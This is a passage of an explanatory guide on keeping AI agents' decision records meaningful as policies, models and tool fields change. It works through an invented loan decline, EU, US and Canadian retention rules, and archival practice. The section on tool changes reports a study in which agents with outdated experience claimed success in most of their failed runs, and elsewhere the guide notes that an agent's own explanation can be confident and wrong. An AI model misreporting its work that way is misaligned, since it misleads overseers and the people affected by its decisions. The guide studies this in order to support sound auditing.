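# Keeping AI agent decision records meaningful as policies and models change

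## Why a stored decision can become unreadable

Organisations keep records of the decisions their AI systems make so that someone can check them later. The check often happens long afterwards, when a customer complains the following year or an auditor samples old cases, and the law may require the organisation to keep the records for even longer. By then, the organisation may have rewritten the rules the system followed, switched to another model and replaced the software that supplied its data. Even a careful reader can then draw the wrong conclusion from a record that has not changed since the system wrote it.

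### What surrounds the model

An AI agent is a model that works towards a task by calling tools and acting on the results. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. It gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive and then continue according to that policy. The rule that decides the claim can therefore come from a file that the agent reads partway through the run and that someone may overwrite next month.

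The model retains none of this on its own. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, explains that the model samples a new answer on every call and keeps only what the surrounding software puts back into its prompt. Information about a particular case has to reach the model through its context, which *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) defines as everything the model receives during a single invocation.

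For an agent that handles loan applications, that material comes from several places. Developers write the prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. The credit department writes the policy, the rules the agent should follow, which may sit in the prompt, a separate document or program code. Tools supply facts and carry out actions. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe them as callable functions with structured interfaces. A tool schema defines that interface field by field, and a good one explains what each field means. Memory is what the agent carries over from earlier sessions. *Memorix* (2026) examines software development agents and finds their memory in ordinary files that the agent may or may not open during a run. Other systems search a store for relevant fragments.

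These parts can change independently. An agent's behaviour depends on all of them, as Anthropic stresses, so a record that names only the model covers just one part of what produced the decision.

### Logs, decision records and audit trails

Agent software usually writes a log as it runs. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. It sets a higher standard for an *audit trail*, which must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the events around an operation, from start to result. "Income tool called, 14:02, success" is a good log line, but it barely helps someone who wants to know why an applicant didn't get a loan.

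A decision record is everything kept about one of an agent's decisions, including the items the record points to, such as the policy text or the tool's answer. ISO's *Information and documentation* (2016), the international standard on managing records, similarly distinguishes records from other information by their role as evidence and their reliance on metadata, the descriptive data that preserve context. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition, people can understand a record outside the system that held it only if somebody has captured its context and structure along with its content.

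An audit trail is the ordered collection of decision records and change records that a reviewer works from. A change record might show when the lender replaced one version of a policy with another. Without change records, the reviewer can't tell which rules governed which decisions.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing records by whether a reviewer can use them alone to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the studies of AI trading agents surveyed in the paper recorded everything the test requires. Asking the agent afterwards does not make up for missing records, because its explanation can be confident and wrong. Such an explanation is of very little use in a dispute, as Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did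 is not a record*.

A decision record must also keep passing the test over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that an agent's decisions must remain reconstructible and verifiable during and after execution. Keeping them that way is difficult, as a small invented case shows.

### A loan declined in March 2025

On 10 March 2025 a lender's agent declines an application for a loan. The system stores one line:

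> decline, debt ratio 0.42, policy C-12, model lender-default

The applicant was paying 1,260 a month on existing debts out of an after-tax income of 3,000, a ratio of 0.42, or 42%. Version 3 of C-12, the lender's policy on existing debt, was in force that day and required a decline above 40%, so the agent's decision was correct.

On 1 June 2025, version 4 of C-12 takes effect and changes the ceiling to 45%. From July, the income tool returns gross income (before tax) in the field that used to hold net income. This applicant's gross income is 4,000. The name "lender-default" also starts to refer to a different model snapshot (a fixed version of a model). On 1 December 2026, nearly 21 months after the decision, the applicant complains.

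The reviewer handling the complaint opens the record, looks up C-12 and finds a ceiling of 45%. The applicant was at 42%, so the decline looks like a breach of policy. The reviewer then recalculates the ratio. The debt figure is still in the application file, the income tool returns 4,000, and the result is 31.5%, so the stored ratio looks wrong as well.

| Income used | Version 3 (decline above 40%) | Version 4 (decline above 45%) |
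|---|---|---|
| Net, 3,000: ratio 42% | Decline | No decline |
| Gross, 4,000: ratio 31.5% | No decline | No decline |

Only one of the four combinations, the one that applied in March 2025, yields the decision the agent made. A reviewer who retrieves version 3 but takes the income from today's tool still finds a breach, and so does a reviewer who has the correct income but uses the current policy.

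The record has integrity in the narrow sense that its entries are as the system wrote them. A hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, would be the same on the day of the complaint as on the day of the decision. Protection against tampering would not have helped this reviewer, because nobody had altered the record.

The line does badly on Ren and colleagues' test. It records the outcome and one derived number, but omits the tool call and the two figures behind that number, 1,260 and 3,000. It also records no human intervention, which could mean that nobody looked at the case or that somebody did and left no note.

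### Four kinds of change

The policy change is the easiest to notice, since the lender made it on purpose and presumably announced it. But the reference "C-12" names a policy without a version, so anyone who looks it up finds whichever text is current.

Changes to the model and its prompt can be harder to notice. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, gives a typical auditor's question as "which model processed this person's data on 15 March". A name like "lender-default" cannot answer it, because the model behind the name can change, as it can with commercial model names. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the name "chat-latest" on 28 May 2026 and updated the snapshot behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. Recording the date with the name helps, but doesn't always identify the version. Anthropic's *Models overview* in 2025 described aliases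 that moved to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of its release, so for some days either version might have answered. Both companies encouraged production users to choose more specific model names.

Even if a model's name stays the same, its behaviour can change. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without renaming either model. An agent that read the same photographed payslip on the 24th and the 26th might have extracted different numbers. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that updates to the software serving a model can also produce minor differences in behaviour, even when the model is unchanged. The record also omits the loan agent's prompt, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the lender has since reworded the instructions for borderline cases.

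Changes in what a tool or a data field means are harder to catch, because every value can stay valid. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) documents a real example in the software that connects agents to GitHub, the code-hosting service. If an agent asks it to create a repository and supplies only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public, but version 1.4.0 makes it private. The request doesn't include the version number, so a reader can't tell from a stored copy whether the repository was created as public.

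The case closest to the income field is a number that keeps its range while its meaning reverses. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) reports that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the task manager Todoist, while priority 4 is the highest in others. The researchers built small services in which a number's meaning reversed this way and tested six models on them, with documentation that gave the number's range but not its meaning. Agents new to the task succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 100% for agents with experience of the current version and 23% for agents whose experience predated the change. In 92% of the failed runs with outdated experience, the agent reported the task as done. These agents sent values to a tool, whereas the loan agent receives one, so the results do not measure how often an income field would mislead it. They do show that an agent's report of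 success is poor evidence that the systems it relies on have not changed.

A record can also become unreadable when its readers lack knowledge that its writers took for granted. In March 2025, everybody in the lender's credit team knew that "debt ratio" meant monthly debt payments over net monthly income and that the ceiling was 40%, so nobody wrote this into the record. A reviewer who joined in 2026 has learned different facts and is more likely to misread the record than someone who knew nothing, who would at least ask. Model names can mislead readers in the same way. In Anthropic's scheme, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that resolves to the latest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a fixed snapshot. The names look alike, so a reader needs to know that Anthropic changed its convention between them.

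Ordinary lending software has much of the same problem, because lenders revised policies and redefined database fields long before they had agents. With conventional software, though, a reviewer could hope to fill gaps in the record by reading the old program or running it again. Ren and colleagues identify three assumptions beneath existing rules for financial records: the logic behind a decision is written down and open to inspection; the system's state is the firm's own book, which staff reconcile daily; and a validated version does the same thing with the same inputs until a controlled change replaces it. An agent's logic is not written down anywhere, the agent may keep its own memory, and it does not reliably give the same answer to the same inputs, so a reviewer often cannot recover from the system what the record lacks.

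### Three questions that need different evidence

The reviewer in the loan case mistakenly answered one question with material that applied to another. A complaint about an old decision can raise at least three different questions.

*What happened?* Only material from the time can answer this: the figures the agent received, the tools it called, its output, and what people did about it. For the loan, the stored line establishes that the agent declined and that it worked with a ratio of 0.42, and today's income tool has no bearing on either fact.

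To check whether the decision was right under the rules of the day, the reviewer needs the recorded facts and the policy text in force on 10 March 2025, and can compare the two without running any model. The recorded 42% exceeds the 40% ceiling, so the decline complied with the policy. Whether 40% was a sensible ceiling is a separate question for the credit department.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) counts a claim about an agent as auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "The decline met policy C-12" fails because it gives no version. Even with the version, the reviewer still has to know which income was used to calculate the ratio. If the records cannot settle that, the verdict is "undecidable", and the audit names the missing record. That would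 have been a more accurate finding than "breach" for the single line in the lender's archive.

The mistake can also hide a real breach. Suppose the agent had approved another applicant in March 2025 at a ratio of 44%. That approval would have broken version 3, but a reviewer checking it against version 4 would have found nothing wrong.

*Would it be decided the same way now?* This may be what the applicant cares about most, since it bears on whether to apply again. The arithmetic points to approval, as both 42% and 31.5% are below 45%. But the current agent doesn't simply apply a formula, and it runs on a different snapshot, perhaps with a different prompt. The lender would have to run the case again, and a single run might not settle the question because the agent can answer differently next time. Whether the new result was approval or denial, it would not be evidence about the decision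 made in March 2025.

Asking the third question can still reveal a current problem. Version 4 took effect a month before the income field changed, so its drafters probably meant the 45% ceiling for net income. If nobody adjusted the ceiling in July, the agent has been applying it to gross income ever since. An applicant with the same income and monthly debts of 1,700 would have a ratio of 42.5% and pass, although those debts take up almost 57% of the applicant's net income.

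## Finding out what must be kept and for how long

The lender in the loan case still had the line that the reviewer misread. Under the shortest retention period in the rules below, the lender could have deleted that line almost 15 months before the complaint arrived. Another rule would have required the lender to keep the applicant's income figure, which the line lacks, until April 2027.

Retention rules differ in which organisations they bind, what material they cover and which event starts the retention period, so comparing only the number of months gives wrong dates. The invented lender has not yet been placed in a country, so its file is convenient for testing several sets of rules.

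### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

The EU's AI Act applies its record-keeping duties only to "high-risk" systems. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, points out that these include systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness. The duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

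The Act divides duties between a provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer, who uses it. A lender that buys a finished loan agent is a deployer, while one that builds an agent around a bought model for its own use is normally both a provider and a deployer.

In the amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the resulting logs, as far as it controls them, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

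Six months is therefore a minimum. A lender whose customers regularly complain after a year would struggle to argue that six months suits the purpose of deciding on loans. Because the duty depends on control of the logs, the lender may have no statutory duty to keep them if a software vendor hosts the agent and holds them. The lender may also have no copy when a complaint comes in, so it needs to settle retention in the contract.

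Article 18 sets a much longer period for different material. The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documentation and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the lender puts a new agent into service on 1 January 2028, the ten years end on 1 January 2038, even if the agent is still deciding cases. The duty to keep the documentation would then end within weeks of a rejection made in December 2037.

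Because the two periods differ, after six months the provider may hold a thorough description of the system but no record of what the system did to any one applicant. The description can still help, because Annex IV of the Act requires it to include the relevant software versions and the changes the provider has made over the system's life. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring change records. But Article 11 also requires the provider to keep the documentation up to date. A team that does this by overwriting the file destroys its description of the system that made last year's decisions, so it should keep a dated copy of each version.

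If EU financial-services law already governs a financial institution's internal arrangements, the institution keeps the logs and technical documentation as part of the records that law requires. A bank in the EU therefore has to look up its retention period in the rules for the service it provides, which differ between services and countries. A lender outside those rules follows the general provisions.

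Under the 2026 amendments, an agent already in service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's recitals equate such a design change with a "substantial modification", meaning one that the provider did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. It is unclear whether a new model snapshot behind the name "lender-default" would qualify, and the answer may depend on whether the provider planned for such swaps. Either way, a lender that says its agent has not changed significantly needs change records to prove it.

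The amended Act gives the EU's AI Office five years from an infringement to fine the operators it supervises directly. A provider could therefore have to answer questions about conduct whose logs it deleted after six months.

None of this governs the decision of March 2025, which predates the duties by more than two and a half years.

### What the Act's logs have to contain

The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that the article defines the contents of a log by purpose and does not mention prompts, context or model versions. The system must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the product after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes do not include explaining an individual decision to an applicant, although other provisions create duties to explain.

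The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those systems must at least be able to log when each use began and ended, the reference database they checked the input against, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A similar list for a loan agent would have included the income figure, the version of C-12 and the name of any human reviewer.

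Still, the purposes imply more than the text spells out. Nobody can tell from logs that a system may have been substantially modified unless the logs show which version was running. To be useful, a record of an agent's version has to include its model snapshot, prompt and tools. This is an inference, and a provider could argue for a narrower one, for instance that its separate release notes already record the version. The provider would then need to be able to match those notes to the logs by date.

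Article 13 helps a little with keeping logs readable. Where relevant, a system's instructions must describe the mechanisms that let deployers "properly collect, store and interpret the logs". The word "interpret" gives deployers a basis for asking a vendor what each logged field means, and for asking again whenever a field changes.

### Two logging standards, neither of them settled

Two technical standards should eventually fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft tied to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international standard as the technical foundation and the European one as its connection to the legal requirements. That connection matters because, once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is legally presumed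 to meet the requirements it covers.

The European draft would extend retention well beyond six months in some cases. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European standards body sent out for comment in May 2026, has the provider consider whether any harm it has identified could be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs long enough for somebody to identify the harm and attribute it. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, including economic interference. Whether a wrongly refused loan is irreversible is arguable, because the lender can reconsider the application, but the applicant may already have lost the house the loan was for. If the harm is irreversible and typically surfaces after 21 months, keeping the log for six months would not meet the draft's requirement.

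The same document defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition supports recording versions, but it is easier to meet than the test Ren and colleagues propose, which is to reconstruct a single decision. Logs could be enough to verify that the loan agent was the approved version doing approved work without recording the applicant's income.

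The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which would have helped the reviewer. If the lender's procedure calls for a person to look at borderline declines, the absence of that review is an event. Recording it in the log would make clear that no review took place, which is ambiguous when the loan line simply doesn't mention human review.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, lists possible sources of log information, including communication between users and the system, communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. For an agent, these correspond to the user's prompts, the tool calls and the retrieved documents. But the draft says that logs "can include" these things, and leaves the choice of which events to log to a risk assessment.

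Its requirements are narrower, at least according to the summary of the 2025 draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), from VDE, the German electrotechnical association. The mandatory information mainly covers errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, plus context such as timestamps and component identifiers. The loan agent worked as intended in March 2025 and raised no error, and the dispute came later. A log designed around faults may contain the least detail about decisions like this one, which looked uneventful at the time.

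The 2025 draft also requires the technical documentation to specify the structure of the log data and to cover retention policies. If the provider puts this in the documentation it must keep under Article 18, the description of the logs will last for ten years, but the logs themselves may be kept for only six months. It would be worse if the logs outlasted the description, but reading an old decision requires both.

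Neither standard was ready to rely on by late 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith, and the German standards institute, DIN, lists it as a 2026 edition in *Artificial intelligence*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had been published and the others were still in development. CEN's listing for 18229-1 projects publication at the end of May 2027, six months before the credit rules start.

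The first edition may also be short-lived. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive round of comments, with the comments going into the next version. An organisation that claims to log "according to EN 18229-1" should therefore record the edition. Otherwise the claim, like "policy C-12", won't identify which version applied.

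### Twenty-five months for credit files in the United States

An American lender would instead be subject to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It requires a creditor to keep the application, any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating" it, the notice of the decision, and any written statement of reasons the creditor gave the applicant. The creditor must keep these records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for most business credit.

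This wording suits agents better than Article 12 does, because it defines the material by its use in the decision. The agent plainly used the income figure of 3,000, which settled the case. The software wrote the figure into the text it sent to the model, so a lender would have a poor argument that nobody "recorded" it, even though it came from a tool and the software discarded it after the run. On this reading, the one-line record falls short of Regulation B, whatever its age.

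It is less clear whether the rule covers the policy text and the prompt. Both are recorded information that the agent used, but neither is about the applicant, and a lender could argue that the rule covers only the applicant's file. For computerised decisions, the official commentary on Regulation B lets a creditor keep only the items it entered into the system from an application, provided it decides mechanically on those items alone. Relying on the commentary is risky for a lender whose agent fetches a document partway through its run or weighs a free-text note, because that agent doesn't decide on entered items alone.

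If the lender notified the applicant on the day of the decision, 10 March 2025, the 25-month retention period ends on 10 April 2027. The complaint of 1 December 2026 arrives a little over four months before that. A lender that kept the log for only six months would have deleted it on 10 September 2025.

Those four months can run out while the complaint is still open. Regulation B requires the lender to suspend deletion when it learns that an enforcement agency is investigating it, or when it is served with a lawsuit under the Act, but not when it receives an ordinary complaint. The lender would have to keep the applicant's written allegation of a violation, but an automatic deletion job could remove the rest of the file on schedule unless the lender placed a hold on it.

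The retention period is also shorter than the time the applicant has to sue. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows a lawsuit up to five years after the violation, which in this case means until March 2030. A lender that deletes the file in April 2027 has met its retention duty, but the applicant still has almost three years to sue, and the lender would no longer have the file.

### What securities rules add about storage

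Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to brokers and dealers, not ordinary lenders, but it is unusually specific about storage. It requires firms to keep core accounting records, such as the daily record of trades, for six years. They must keep many other records for three years, including communications that relate to the firm's "business as such".

Since 2023, a firm that keeps these records electronically has had two options. It can use write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or erasing a record during the retention period. Or it can keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it where applicable, so that the firm can re-create the original record. The rule's term for this is "audit trail", which here means only the edit history of a single record.

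Both options protect integrity, which the lender's one-line record had all along.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerages, has addressed agents more directly. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. The loan line lacks almost exactly this information. But the report creates no new legal duties, so departing from it by not storing prompts does not in itself break a rule.

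### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

For 15 years American banks managed their models under the guidance letter SR 11-7. It called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions, which is close to what a stranger needs from a decision record. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*.

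The exclusion removes agents from one guidance document but does not change Regulation B. For any tool that a bank has marked "out of scope", Regulatory Council advises auditors to ask whether the bank can still trace which decisions the tool influences, whose data it touches and who approved it. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, similarly argues that banks still have to face the risks, even if regulators think the technology is moving too fast for definitive guidance. Splitting the records would also make decisions harder to review. A loan agent may call a traditional credit-scoring model as one of its tools. The scoring model presumably stays within SR 26-2 while the agent falls outside it, but a reviewer needs the records of both to understand the decision.

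Examiners have meanwhile received material that does cover agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, has a framework for "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI. The framework covers agents and uses such as credit decisioning, and has a section on documentation and auditability. State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, their umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. An examiner may therefore still ask about agents that a bank has dropped from its model inventory because of SR 26-2.

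Canada's Guideline E-23, by contrast, expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model. The guideline, from the federal bank and insurance regulator OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers how institutions identify, document, approve and monitor their models over the whole life cycle, but it does not specify how long a bank must keep the record of a single loan decision. A Canadian lender has to find that retention period elsewhere.

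| Rule | Who must comply | Material and period | Reach into prompts, context and versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Logs: appropriate to the purpose, at least six months | Not named; versions arguably implied |
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 | Providers | Technical documentation: ten years from market or service date | Software versions and system changes, no individual cases |
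| Regulation B | US creditors | Information used in evaluating an application: 25 months from notice (12 for most business credit) | Facts in the context, yes; prompt and policy text unclear |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers and dealers | Three or six years, depending on the record | Depends on whether the item counts as a required record |
| SR 26-2 | US banks | Guidance on managing models | Agentic AI outside its scope |
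| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Canadian banks and insurers | Model documentation, from May 2027; no fixed period for single decisions | AI models within scope |

### Are prompts and traces business records?

An agent's trace is the step-by-step log of a run: the prompts, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. An organisation's duty to keep a trace often depends on whether the trace fits a category that lawmakers wrote with letters, ledgers and application forms in mind.

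One argument against treating traces as records is that much of a trace resembles the search queries, calculator entries and abandoned drafts that nobody expected a loan officer to archive. Traces are also bulky, repeat personal data at each step, and contain text that an opposing lawyer could quote out of context. According to the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down. VDE reports that the draft reserves long-term storage for logs that an organisation needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

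Rule 17a-4's communications clause includes internal memoranda, so a message can count even if it never leaves the firm. The medium is no defence either. The SEC has fined dozens of brokerages for failing to keep business messages that their staff sent through WhatsApp and personal texts. But those messages were between people. An employee's instruction to an agent may be similar enough to a message to a colleague to count. An agent's call to an income database is much less similar, and firms can reasonably argue that it isn't a communication.

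That argument helps a lender less, because Regulation B's requirement depends on what the creditor used, not on the word "communication". The ISO standard on managing records similarly identifies a record by its role as evidence. With a human loan officer, the evidence was in the application file, and the calculator entries added little. With an agent, the context may be the only place where the income, the debts and the 40% ceiling appeared together, and discarding it as scratch paper would then discard the evidence.

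Courts can also order an organisation to preserve material that no retention rule covers. In May 2025 a US judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months. The judge could order this because the chats might be evidence, whether or not they were OpenAI's business records.

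"Business record" also has a separate meaning in American evidence law, and people sometimes confuse the two. The federal hearsay exception for business records requires, among other things, that the information came from someone with knowledge at or near the time and that keeping such records was a regular practice. An AI agent doesn't clearly fit the description "someone with knowledge", so a firm may have to keep a trace but need another legal basis for admitting it in court. Capturing traces consistently, starting before any dispute, helps with both retention and admissibility.

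It makes sense to classify the parts of a trace by what they did. In the loan case, the lender should treat the income tool's response, the debt figure, the policy text the agent read, its standing instructions, the output and any human intervention as parts of the credit file. The lender can delete failed connection attempts and formatting calls after a short period, provided they had no effect on the result. Some entries are hard to classify. For example, a retry may look like noise even though the first attempt returned a different income. A lender that can't sort the entries reliably should keep the whole trace for the longer period, at least until it knows what its agent's traces contain.

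### Choosing a period

A workable method starts from dates, because rules with the same number of months can expire at different times.

1. **List the roles.** The lender may be a provider, a deployer and a creditor at once, and each role brings its own rules. Note the country, the product and whether a vendor holds any of the material.
2. **Write down each clock's starting event.** For Regulation B this is the notice to the applicant. For technical documentation under the AI Act it is the day the system went on the market or into service.
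3. **Add the periods in which someone can challenge the decision.** These include time limits for lawsuits, for complaints to an ombudsman and for action by a regulator. They are not retention duties, but they show when the lender may need the file.
4. **Take the latest date and add a margin**, because a claim that somebody files on the last day may reach the lender weeks later.
5. **Check for an upper limit.** Data-protection law may require the lender to erase or cut down personal data sooner, and it may have to keep some items and remove others.
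6. **Give every shared item the latest date of any decision that relied on it.** This applies to policy versions, prompts, tool schemas and change records.
7. **Suspend deletion when a complaint arrives.** The hold has to cover the shared items as well as the applicant's own file.

For the American version of the loan, step 2 gives 10 April 2027 and step 3 gives 10 March 2030, five years after the decision. With a six-month margin, the lender would keep the decision record until 10 September 2030, subject to step 5. An approved loan would need a separate calculation because the borrower can raise questions throughout the loan and for some time after.

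Deletion software tends to get step 6 wrong. Version 3 of C-12 remained in force until 31 May 2025, and the agent may have turned down another applicant that day. The lender would then have to keep that person's record and version 3 until 30 November 2030, almost three months after it could delete the first applicant's record. A deletion job that counts from the date version 3 was written, or from the first decision under it, would remove the text while people could still challenge decisions that depended on it. The lender also has to keep the record of the switch to version 4 for at least as long as version 3.

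## Deciding what future readers will need explained

Even if the lender keeps its loan file until September 2030, the file is useful only if somebody can still understand it. The reviewer in December 2026 had the stored line but misread it, partly because nobody had written down what "debt ratio" meant. Archivists have worked on this problem for decades, and their best-known treatment of it is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a model of what an organisation must do to keep digital information understandable. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of national space agencies, wrote the model, and ISO adopted it as ISO 14721. The third edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices*, came out in March 2025.

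OAIS supplies concepts and duties, and leaves the choice of software and storage to the organisation. It defines an archive as any organisation that accepts responsibility for preserving information for a defined group of readers. A lender probably doesn't think of itself as an archive, but ISO considers the model relevant even to facilities that hold information temporarily, since they are likely to find that some of it has to last. "Long term" means any period long enough for changes in technology, or in what readers know, to become a concern. The loan record reached that point in less than twelve weeks, when version 4 of C-12 replaced version 3.

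### Explanations that need explanations

In OAIS, *representation information* is whatever a reader needs to interpret stored data. A public draft of the third edition (CCSDS, 2020) gives the example of a file of coordinates. The reader has to know that the bytes are text characters, where each number sits in the file, which numbers are latitudes and which are longitudes, and that all of them are in degrees. Someone who knows only how to decode the characters can print the table perfectly without learning that it describes places on Earth.

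The draft distinguishes structure (how the data are arranged) from semantics (what they stand for), and puts everything else, such as software, in another category. The income tool's switch to gross income in July 2025 changed the semantics but not the structure.

Explanations are stored data too, so they may also need explaining. For example, many datasets are stored as CSV files, which hold tables as plain text with commas between the values. The CSV specification refers to the ASCII character standard without reproducing it, so an archive that keeps the specification must also keep the ASCII standard, or at least a record of where to find it. Without a limit, this chain of explanations would be hopeless to maintain. Kilbride, writing for the Digital Preservation Coalition, compares the apparent result to a map of all knowledge at a scale of 1:1.

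An archive can stop adding explanations once its readers, given what they already know, can understand the data and every explanation they rely on. OAIS calls these readers the *designated community* and what they already know their *knowledge base*. They must be able to manage without special resources, which under OAIS include named individuals. A record that makes sense only after a phone call to the person who drafted C-12 doesn't qualify, even if that person still works for the lender and remembers the answer.

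### Working through one field

CCSDS included a five-step procedure in its draft for finding the explanations that a set of data needs. Adapted to the loan record, it goes like this:

1. Decide exactly which data need explaining. Here it is the field "debt ratio 0.42".
2. Find or write an explanation that covers all of it. "Monthly debt payments divided by monthly income" is a plausible first attempt.
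3. Look for anything in that explanation that the readers couldn't interpret, explain it, and check the new text in the same way. "Income" needs a definition, which leads to the income tool's schema.
4. Check the file format of each explanation. If version 3 of C-12 is a word-processor file, readers need software that opens it or a copy in a simpler format.
5. Treat the data and all the explanations as one set. They can sit in different places, provided the links between them are precise.

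Step 3 takes the most work, because the first explanation usually looks complete to its writer. The explanation in step 2 would not have helped the reviewer, who could still have divided 1,260 by 4,000. The lender has to settle several more points to make the explanation usable, and how much it must write out depends on the reader.

| What the reader needs | Answer for March 2025 | Compliance officer | Outside auditor | Applicant |
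|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Monthly payments on existing debts, divided by monthly income | Probably knows it | Needs it | Needs it in everyday words |
| Net or gross | Net: 3,000 after tax | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it, and can check the figure |
| Units | Monthly amounts in one currency; 0.42 means 42% | Knows them | Needs the period and currency | Needs them |
| Limit | Decline above 40% | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
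| Policy version | C-12, version 3 | Needs the number, can look up the text | Needs the text itself | Needs only the rule that applied |
| Source of the income figure | Income tool, under its schema of that date | Needs the old schema | Needs the old schema | Needs the name of the source |

Omitting a detail as small as a rounding rule can mislead a later reader. Suppose the lender's software stores ratios to two decimal places but compares the unrounded figure with the 40% ceiling. An applicant who pays 1,212 a month out of 3,000 has a ratio of 0.404, so the agent must decline. The record shows 0.40, which is not above the ceiling, so a reviewer who doesn't know about the rounding will wrongly conclude that the agent breached the policy.

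The compliance officer is the easiest reader to neglect because they need the fewest explanations. CCSDS warned in its draft that expert readers are a particular risk, because jargon that everyone seems to understand may be short-lived. The lender should therefore write out anything its staff might later define differently, even if it seems obvious at the time.

An outside auditor knows what gross income is and how credit policies work, but not which choices this lender made. The auditor may also have no login to the lender's systems, so the record needs to include the text of version 3 of the credit policy, not just a link to an internal page. It doesn't need to define ordinary accounting terms.

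The explanation for the applicant has to continue down to everyday language, but it covers fewer subjects because an applicant has no use for a tool schema. The applicant is also the only one of the three readers who knows whether 3,000 and 1,260 were the right figures, and can't use that knowledge if the account gives only their ratio.

Underdown and Talboom, of the UK's National Archives, point out that OAIS requires an archive to define its readers, called the designated community, but gives no method for choosing them. They cite the researcher Rhiannon Bettivia, who concluded from interviews with OAIS authors that this community has to be someone, real or not, and can't be everybody. An archive that served everybody would have to collect an unmanageable number of explanations or expect too much knowledge from its readers. It can still serve several groups. *Designated Community*, an article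 on uncertainty and risk in making this choice, stresses potential readers over current ones. The previous edition of OAIS (CCSDS, 2012) described a trade-off between keeping the minimum that readers need and keeping more to widen the readership.

The outside auditor is probably the best choice for the lender. Explanations that satisfy an auditor will also serve compliance officers who join later, and staff can draw on them when they write to an applicant. An entry for this field might read:

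> *Debt ratio*: monthly payments on existing debts divided by monthly income after tax, both in the currency of the application. Income comes from the income tool, under the schema in force on the decision date. The software stores the ratio to two decimal places but compares the unrounded figure with the ceiling in policy C-12. Version 3 of the policy, in force on 10 March 2025, requires a decline above 0.40.

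### Describing the record as well as its contents

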